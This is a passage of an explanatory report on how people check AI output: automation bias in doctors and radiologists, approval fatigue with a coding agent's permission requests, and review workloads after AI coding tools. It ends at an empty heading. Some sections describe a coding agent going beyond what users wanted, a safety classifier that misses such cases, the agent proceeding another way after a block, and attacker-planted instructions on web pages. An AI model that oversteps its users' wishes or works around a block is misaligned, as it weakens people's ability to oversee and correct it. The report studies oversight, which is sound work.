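A more reliable model still leaves fewer undetected faults. When the share of faulty outputs falls from 10% to 1%, the number of missed faults per 1,000 outputs falls from 16 to 3, about a fivefold improvement rather than a tenfold one. But people then have to check an average of 143 outputs to catch one fault, up from 12.

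Later experiments disagree about how much of the effect comes from haste. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. This suggests that people had often pressed "no" too quickly and immediately realised their mistake. Wolfe and colleagues offered the same option in a harder search of simulated luggage, but people still missed rare targets. The team concluded that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they say "yes" but doesn't change their ability to tell targets from other objects. This may explain why David Gur and colleagues found no effect in 2003 when they varied the share of diseased cases between 2% and 28%. They measured how well radiologists could tell sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of how much evidence the radiologists required before calling a patient sick.

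Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The six may also have taken more care because they knew it was a test. All these experiments used images, so the percentages may be quite different for reports or code.

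### Doctors with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by inserting mistakes into an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

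Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages cover six cases, and both groups received good advice in three of them. If the errors affected scores only in the other three, they lowered reasoning scores there by about 23 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

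Half of the advice was wrong in that group, far more than a doctor would normally meet. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

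In one study, when a diagnostic assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the cases misled both people and the assistant. The evidence for automation bias is therefore the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

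Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had received an assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't. However, the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

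### Expertise and warnings

Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but less than one might hope. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

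| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the machine's suggestions were right. Most of the benefit of experience appeared on the rare occasions when the machine was wrong. A manager who judged reviewers by their everyday results would therefore see little reason to pay for the most experienced ones.

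Other experiments find much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. People also defer more as an answer gets harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which is a problem for scalable oversight.

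Warnings take almost no time and can make people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify 60 images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment.

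A third experiment added people who worked without AI, and they made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning. Participants only had to see which of two colours was more common, so they could easily have ignored the AI. A warning therefore reduces automation bias without removing it, and a developer can't count a warned reviewer as an independent one.

### Approving an agent's requests

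Coding agents create a new kind of monitoring job. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

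The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have taken more care on a real project. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who clicked fastest may simply have seen the most requests. Anthropic also had a product to justify, an automated classifier that approves or blocks actions for the user. Even so, the command was meant to be obvious, and a subtle one would presumably have got past more people.

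By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval and interrupt more often than newer users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and remain ready to step in, instead of approving every step.

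That is plausible, but someone who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Switching off these approvals could therefore raise the interruption rate by itself. Interruptions also don't always involve checking. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stopped Claude for being slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Among businesses and developers who connect to Claude directly, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, and probably more places where a serious fault could occur.

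### What the remedies cost

Managers can plant prepared faults in the queue so that faults aren't too rare, then tell the reviewer afterwards and remove them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it.

At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, reviewers of 1,000 reports with ten real faults would catch seven of them. Planting 100 more faulty reports would raise the share of faulty ones to 10%, and the reviewers would then catch 8.4 of the real faults on average. At 18 minutes each, checking the planted reports would take 30 hours, or about 21 hours for each additional real fault caught, and someone would also have to write them.

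Short practice sessions may be a better use of time. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that brief periods with many targets and full feedback kept people alert to rare targets later, without feedback. Forty practice requests like Claude Code's would take just over three minutes at five seconds each, but ten practice reports would take three hours.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in 2021. The designs reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, but participants liked them least. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Deciding first should also protect against the bias that the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* showed after reading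 the AI's answer.

People can change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

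An independent judgement takes as long as a check without AI help. In the company example, that is 30 minutes per report instead of 18, plus perhaps five to compare the two verdicts, so doing it for every report would take longer than having no AI help at all. Doing it for a random tenth of the reports adds an average of 1.7 minutes per report, which leaves most of the 12-minute saving.

Rotating reviewers deals with fatigue, but each reviewer still sees few faults. If Mackworth's figures applied here, changing reviewers every half-hour would keep misses at about 16% instead of 26%. The largest test, by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), found no such benefit. It covered English breast screening services that read mammograms for about 1.2 million women. In half of the batches, the second radiologist read the cases in a different order from the first, so that the two would tire at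 different points. Radiologists found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were different and 0.87% when they were the same, and detection didn't fall over the course of a batch.

Changing reviewers can add a lot of preparation time, whereas changing the order of the cases adds none. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who takes over a long agent session needs similar preparation, which would take up at least half of a half-hour turn.

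The remaining remedy is to ask people fewer, more important questions. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some users who refuse a plan have only changed their minds, but the refusals still suggest that people read plans. A plan also replaces many small questions with one that the user knows enough to answer.

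A classifier can handle minor permission requests. In the experiment with testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A user who spends five seconds on each of 1,000 requests spends 83 minutes in total. If those requests are harmless, the classifier would raise about four false alarms, which would take eight minutes to handle at two minutes each. After a block, Claude usually finds another way to proceed without asking the user.

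The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17% of them. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. The experiment also does not show how well people would do if they saw only the doubtful requests, where faults would be more common.

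### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check a machine less often than its reliability and the consequences of a failure would justify. By this standard, a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some failures in one while checking the others.

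A check is worth doing if p·d·L is greater than c, where p is the chance of a fault, d is the chance of catching it, L is the number of hours lost if it is missed, and c is the number of hours the check takes. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and 20 seconds of careful reading catches 80% of the dangerous ones, then reading every request is worthwhile only if a dangerous action would lose more than about 69 hours. Clicking through requests to edit scratch files is therefore sensible, but doing the same with access to a company's production database probably isn't.

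It is hard to tell whether people make this distinction in practice. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average. The survey can't show whether they were skimming the safe passages and reading the risky ones, or had stopped paying attention. Clinicians who had seen the AI make errors checked more, while those who trusted it more checked less. Both patterns would be reasonable if the clinicians based their trust on experience with similar work.

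Experience is a poor guide to an agent's reliability when its faults stay hidden. A user who has approved 5,000 requests without noticing any damage may have been lucky, or may not have found the damage yet. Past reliability is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle a web page where an attacker has planted instructions for it.

Careful reading is easier to justify when requests are sorted by consequence. Anthropic used Claude to classify actions and estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If these included every dangerous request, one in 80 irreversible requests would be dangerous, and reading them carefully would save time overall whenever a dangerous action lost more than about 33 minutes. Reading the eight irreversible requests in every 1,000 would take less than three minutes, compared with five and a half hours for all 1,000.

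## What happened to code review after AI coding tools

In code review, a developer submits a pull request, and colleagues read the change, comment on it and perhaps ask for revisions until one approves it. Platforms such as GitHub record the time of every submission, comment and approval. These records start years before AI coding tools became common, which makes them the best large-scale evidence on whether human work shifts to checking when production becomes easier.

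Code review records show when a reviewer approved a change, but not how long the reviewer spent reading it. An approval without a written comment may follow half an hour of careful reading or a two-second glance.

### Minutes spent on AI output

METR measured working time directly in a randomised trial in early 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

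METR also analysed screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Those 11 minutes are more than half the size of the 19-minute slowdown, but developers also saved some time on writing code and looking things up, so checking doesn't explain the slowdown by itself.

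METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR considers these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those may well have been the tasks on which AI saved the most time. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

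The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. Both METR trials also measured only the time of the person doing the task, not the time colleagues spend reviewing any extra code that person submits.

### More changes for each reviewer

The most detailed account of what happens to those colleagues is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, based on records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The firm set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

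It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. They were active about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

AI use probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI. A small part of that rise came when developers first used the tools, and the rest built up over months. The gain was much larger in newer repositories (collections of code) than in those from before 2022, where it wasn't statistically significant. Both findings may help explain why METR's first trial, a shorter study of mature projects,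 found no gain.

The firm also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
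| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silently approved | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares make it look as if people were doing less reviewing. But a smaller share of a much larger number can still be more work. Suppose the firm had 100 pull requests to deal with in early 2025, and therefore 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages gives roughly these numbers:

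| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silently approved | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. Silent approvals nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

If a review with comments takes ten minutes and a silent approval takes two, total human reviewing time rises from 490 minutes to 942, while the average per pull request falls from 4.9 minutes to 3.0. The two-minute figure is a guess, but the total rises by 67% even if silent approvals take no time, and by 137% if they take as long as reviews with comments. For the total to have fallen, reviewers would have had to spend at least 40% less time on each review than before.

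Reviewers may have sped up somewhat, since they had much more to read. Allowing for the larger average size of pull requests, changed code per reviewer grew about 2.4 times. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

This resembles automation complacency, but a silent approval doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. The reviewer may have found nothing to add, especially if an AI tool had already pointed out the obvious faults. Some of the change was also deliberate, because towards the end of the period the firm began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so nobody had to look at them.

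It is also uncertain how much of the change in review was due to AI. He and colleagues used comparison groups to estimate the effect of AI on developers' output, but for review across the firm they only describe the trend. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents started contributing there, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so the trend may have causes other than agents. The comparison is imperfect because developers in the second group could have used AI tools that left no trace in the records.

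### Reviews at hundreds of firms

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) use a much larger sample in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity, and combine staff records with coding activity, task progress, calendars and AI tool use. They compare changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

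The results depend on the version of the paper. An early version covered 500 companies, according to Jellyfish. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a version of 14 November that covers 655 firms and runs five months longer. The podcast episode *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from Software Architektur im Stream, also reports 655 firms for the newer sample, with 720,542 developers. The table compares the estimated effects of coding agents in the two versions.

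| | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

In both versions, firms produce more code after adopting agents, and reviewers leave more comments and take longer to approve it. The August version also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. Older AI assistants, which mostly suggested code as a developer typed, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised the number of pull requests by 5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

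The figures most relevant to verification labour are in the November version. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7% fall in coding labour and a 43.4% rise in review labour. With those changes, a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and five reviewing it would spend 15.5 hours writing and 7.2 reviewing. Nearly half of the 4.5 hours saved on writing would go into extra review, so total hours would fall by 2.4. Total hours would rise only if review had originally taken up more than about a third of the combined time.

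These percentages are less certain than the counts of pull requests and comments. Woodruff doesn't explain how Chen and Stratton estimated labour. Code records and calendars show what people did and when they had meetings, but not how long someone looked at a pull request, so the economists must have inferred the hours, perhaps from the mix of recorded activities or from their model of how firms produce software. An estimate based on activity could be far off if, for example, a typical comment now takes less time to write.

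The labour seems to have moved within firms rather than into or out of them. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

If the November estimates are right, most of the extra review labour comes from the increase in pull requests. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labour by 43.4%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, so review labour per task rose by about 26%, while coding labour per task fell by about 32%.

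### Delay is not effort

The November version also splits the time from submission to approval into two parts. According to Woodruff, pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the "active review" that follows takes 58.5% longer. Active review probably includes a lot of waiting as well as work. If people spent 58.5% more working time on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have risen by about 115%, not 43.4%.

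He and colleagues measured the same kind of delay at their firm. They compared pull requests that the firm had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end and received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The extra comments suggest a little more human effort, but far too little to explain the delay. The comparison may also be biased against AI if developers use it for harder tasks.

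Delays across the firm rose, then fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through a review with human comments. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. For pull requests that received a human comment, that threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume rose sharply.

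A firm can cut its average review delay without anyone reading faster, by giving fewer pull requests a careful review. If 40 out of 100 pull requests wait three days for a careful review and the other 60 wait one day for a lighter one, the average is 1.8 days. If only 20 get a careful review, the average falls to 1.4 days, even though each type of review takes as long as before.

### Why the findings differ

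Woodruff argued that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew the claim after reading the Harvard study, which found that reviews at 655 firms had become slower and drawn more comments. The firm that He and colleagues studied seems closer to what Woodruff first described.

The difference in volume may explain much of this. Pull requests rose by about a third at the average firm and more than tripled at the other. Suppose the second firm had also spent 6% more labour on each pull request, as the November estimates imply for the average firm. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each reviewer would have had to spend about 2.2 times as long on reviews. Someone who used to spend five hours a week on reviews would have needed to spend eleven. People can fit in an extra hour or two of review, but at some point they have to read less carefully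 or leave some changes to a machine.

The firm had also set a target for merged pull requests, which slow reviews made harder to reach. He and colleagues checked whether authors had split up their work to meet the target and found no sign of that. They couldn't tell whether reviewers approved changes faster to help colleagues meet it. Most firms in the larger sample presumably had no such public target, but firms that pay for detailed data on their engineers may be more careful than average.

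The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted comments differently. One measured the share of pull requests with at least one human comment, and the other measured the average number of comments per change. Suppose four out of ten pull requests receive two comments each, and a year later only two out of ten receive any, but those two get six each. The share with comments has halved, while the average has risen from 0.8 to 1.2. This could happen if reviewers concentrated on the changes that worried them. AI review tools, which 79.1% of firms in the November sample had adopted, may also have added to the comment count, although Woodruff says people still wrote most of the comments.

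Both studies suggest that the total amount of human review increased. Review labour rose by an estimated 43.4% in the larger sample, and the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds at the single firm. The studies differ mainly on how much attention each change gets. An average over hundreds of firms can easily include some where reviewers skim, and we can't generalise to most firms from one with an unusually large rise in output.

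More reviewers would help, but firms can't easily find qualified ones. In the November sample, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms chose reviewers at random. New employees need time to learn the code before they are much use as reviewers. In research that He and colleagues cite, AI's extra output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, in which 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

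### From more code to finished software

If people have to review and integrate all the new code, finished software should increase much less than code does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI already.

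The table shows how much activity increased for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request may contain several commits. A release is a version of the software that developers package for people to use.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
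| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The same pattern appears for each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues fit a model to these results in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, like cars and drivers when every trip needs one of each, while at high values plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Their results are consistent with an elasticity of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a lack of human effort.

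To see what this means in practice, take a team that produces finished software from code (C) and human review (R), which matter equally at the start. Set both to 1. With an elasticity of σ, a standard formula for output is

Y = (½·Cᵖ + ½·Rᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

For σ = 0.25, p is −3. If AI doubles the amount of code and the amount of human review stays the same, output becomes (½·2⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.21, an increase of 21%. The table gives the increase for other elasticities.

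| Elasticity | Twice as much code | Ten times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 450% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because the stage that doesn't improve limits total output, as in Amdahl's law. If the team doubled both its code and its review, output would double.

In the example, once the team has twice as much code, 10% more code raises output by about 1%, while 10% more review raises it by about 9%. A manager with money for only one should spend it on review, or on anything that makes review quicker.

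The full model has several stages, and AI can help at more than one of them. Its human effort includes combining changes and preparing releases as well as review. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from how the gains shrink between stages and didn't measure anyone's hours. Their estimate supports the idea that human work limits output, but it can't show how much of that work is checking.

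The number of releases may also rise slowly for reasons unrelated to review. Teams can put more into each release instead of publishing more often, and developers may use AI to try out ideas they never intended to publish. Most of the data come from public projects, which may release software differently from companies. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. This could reflect a lack of demand, which faster review wouldn't fix.

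Private firms show a similar gap, though, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to public projects. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found a 30% rise in lines of code but could rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. They also used a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become bigger. Their November estimate, which used five more months of data and somewhat fewer firms, was slightly above that limit, at 13.7%.

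Woodruff also reports a simulation from the November version, in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Such five-year forecasts depend heavily on the model, but the gap gives managers a reason to want faster approvals. They could speed up approvals with smaller changes and better tests, or by asking reviewers to read less, and records of approval times would not show which method they had used.

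### What reverts and bug counts miss

A firm that reads less of its code saves labour only if quality holds up. Neither study found an obvious decline. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly in the larger sample.

He and colleagues also looked at what developers did after merging AI-authored changes. Within a week, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers who were using AI heavily were apparently busier, and didn't spend an unusual share of their time on repairs. The test can't show whether a fix was related to the earlier change, and it misses fixes by other developers.

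The number of reverts can rise even when the revert rate is steady. If 1% of pull requests are reverts, a firm that goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 goes from 10 reverts to 31. Someone has to notice each problem and undo the change, so the repair work roughly triples. At the firm in question, the number of reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests.

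The revert rate also misses most kinds of faults. Developers often fix a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. They may put up with code that works but is hard to maintain, and they can't revert a security hole that nobody has found. If reviewers read less code, the revert rate could even fall for a while, because reviewers sometimes notice mistakes in existing code as they read.

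The revert rate is especially uninformative about rare, serious faults. Suppose one pull request in 10,000 causes a serious outage, and weaker review doubles that to two. Even if the firm reverts all of them, the revert rate rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice among ordinary monthly changes.

Bug reports have a similar weakness, since they count only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Woodruff points out that they reveal little about outages, for which the study has no data. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages from AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. The number of bug reports may also have stayed stable because AI-written code is as good as human code, or because it is worse and reviewers are catching the extra faults. In the second case, people are maintaining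 quality by spending more time on review, and quality would fall at a firm that cut back.

The firm with the 3.1-fold increase could have experienced engineers read a random sample of the pull requests that no person reviewed. Reading 300 pull requests of median size would take about 37 hours at 500 lines an hour. If the engineers can recognise every serious fault and find none in the sample, the firm could conclude that at most 1% of its unreviewed changes have one.

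## Whether AI code reviewers relieve human reviewers

As AI review tools spread through the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. These tools write critiques of code, so their use at work is a field test of whether AI-written critique saves people time. A review with such a tool usually goes like this:

1. An author, who may have used AI to write the code, opens a pull request.
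2. Within minutes, the tool comments on particular lines, pointing out possible bugs and suggesting changes.
3. The author fixes some of what the tool found and dismisses or ignores the rest.
4. A human reviewer reads the change, checks the tool's comments and the author's responses, and looks for faults the tool missed.
5. The reviewer approves the change or asks for more work.

The human reviewer saves time if the author has already fixed the obvious faults, but loses time on every wrong or trivial comment from the AI.

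### What developers at one company reported

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied a large multinational software company that gives its developers wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews.

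| Topic | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Speed of their reviews with AI | 68% faster, 11% slower |
| Quality of their reviews with AI | 78% better, 4% worse |
| Keeping up with reviews since colleagues began writing code with AI | 56% harder, 22% easier |
| Feeling more drained by review than before | 56% agree, 24% disagree |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% more often, 19% less often |

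Faster reviews don't contradict the difficulty of keeping up, because there are also more of them (the volume effect).

Newman and colleagues also compared four measures of AI review, such as how often respondents used it, with how much difficulty respondents had keeping up. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. Respondents who had used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

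This doesn't show that the tools add work, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to adopt them. Suppose reviewers with 12 hours of reviews a week adopt a tool that cuts this to nine, while those with six hours do not. In a survey, the tool's users would still report more review time than non-users, nine hours against six, although the tool had cut their own by a quarter. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

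The survey also included few people to compare the users with. About 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and only 1% had no experience of it. Respondents answered detailed questions either about AI review or about review in general, so those who reported faster reviews were mostly different people from those who reported trouble keeping up. The reports of faster reviews are also only impressions, and developers in METR's early-2025 trial badly misjudged their speed.

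The survey shows more clearly what work AI comments create. Of the people who answered questions about their response to such comments, 89% had checked whether a comment was valid or relevant. At least half the time, 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify, 54% saw it miss important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer.

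### Signal and noise on public projects

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that only an AI tool had commented on with those that only people had commented on. The pull requests came from public GitHub projects, and coding agents had written the changes.

| Outcome | Only AI tools commented (281) | Only people commented (1,176) |
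|---|---|---|
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

They then measured how useful the comments were on the 98 AI-reviewed requests that maintainers had closed without merging. They counted a comment as signal if it concerned something like a crash, a security hole or a design problem, and as noise otherwise. In 60% of these requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal. Reviewers would spend ten minutes per useful comment under the false-alarm formula for AI-written critiques if each comment takes three minutes to examine and 30% are useful.

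Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but they didn't score the comments on the 127 merged requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy. They also identified signal mainly by searching for keywords, so a good comment that lacked them could count as noise. Another plausible explanation for the difference in merge rates is that maintainers who have no interest in a change neither comment on it nor merge it, whatever the tool writes.

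Their results cast doubt on a popular sales argument for AI reviewers. Qodo, which sells one, reports that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. This figure doesn't show that human review of those pull requests was unnecessary, or even that nobody read the code.

### Experiments that timed reviewers

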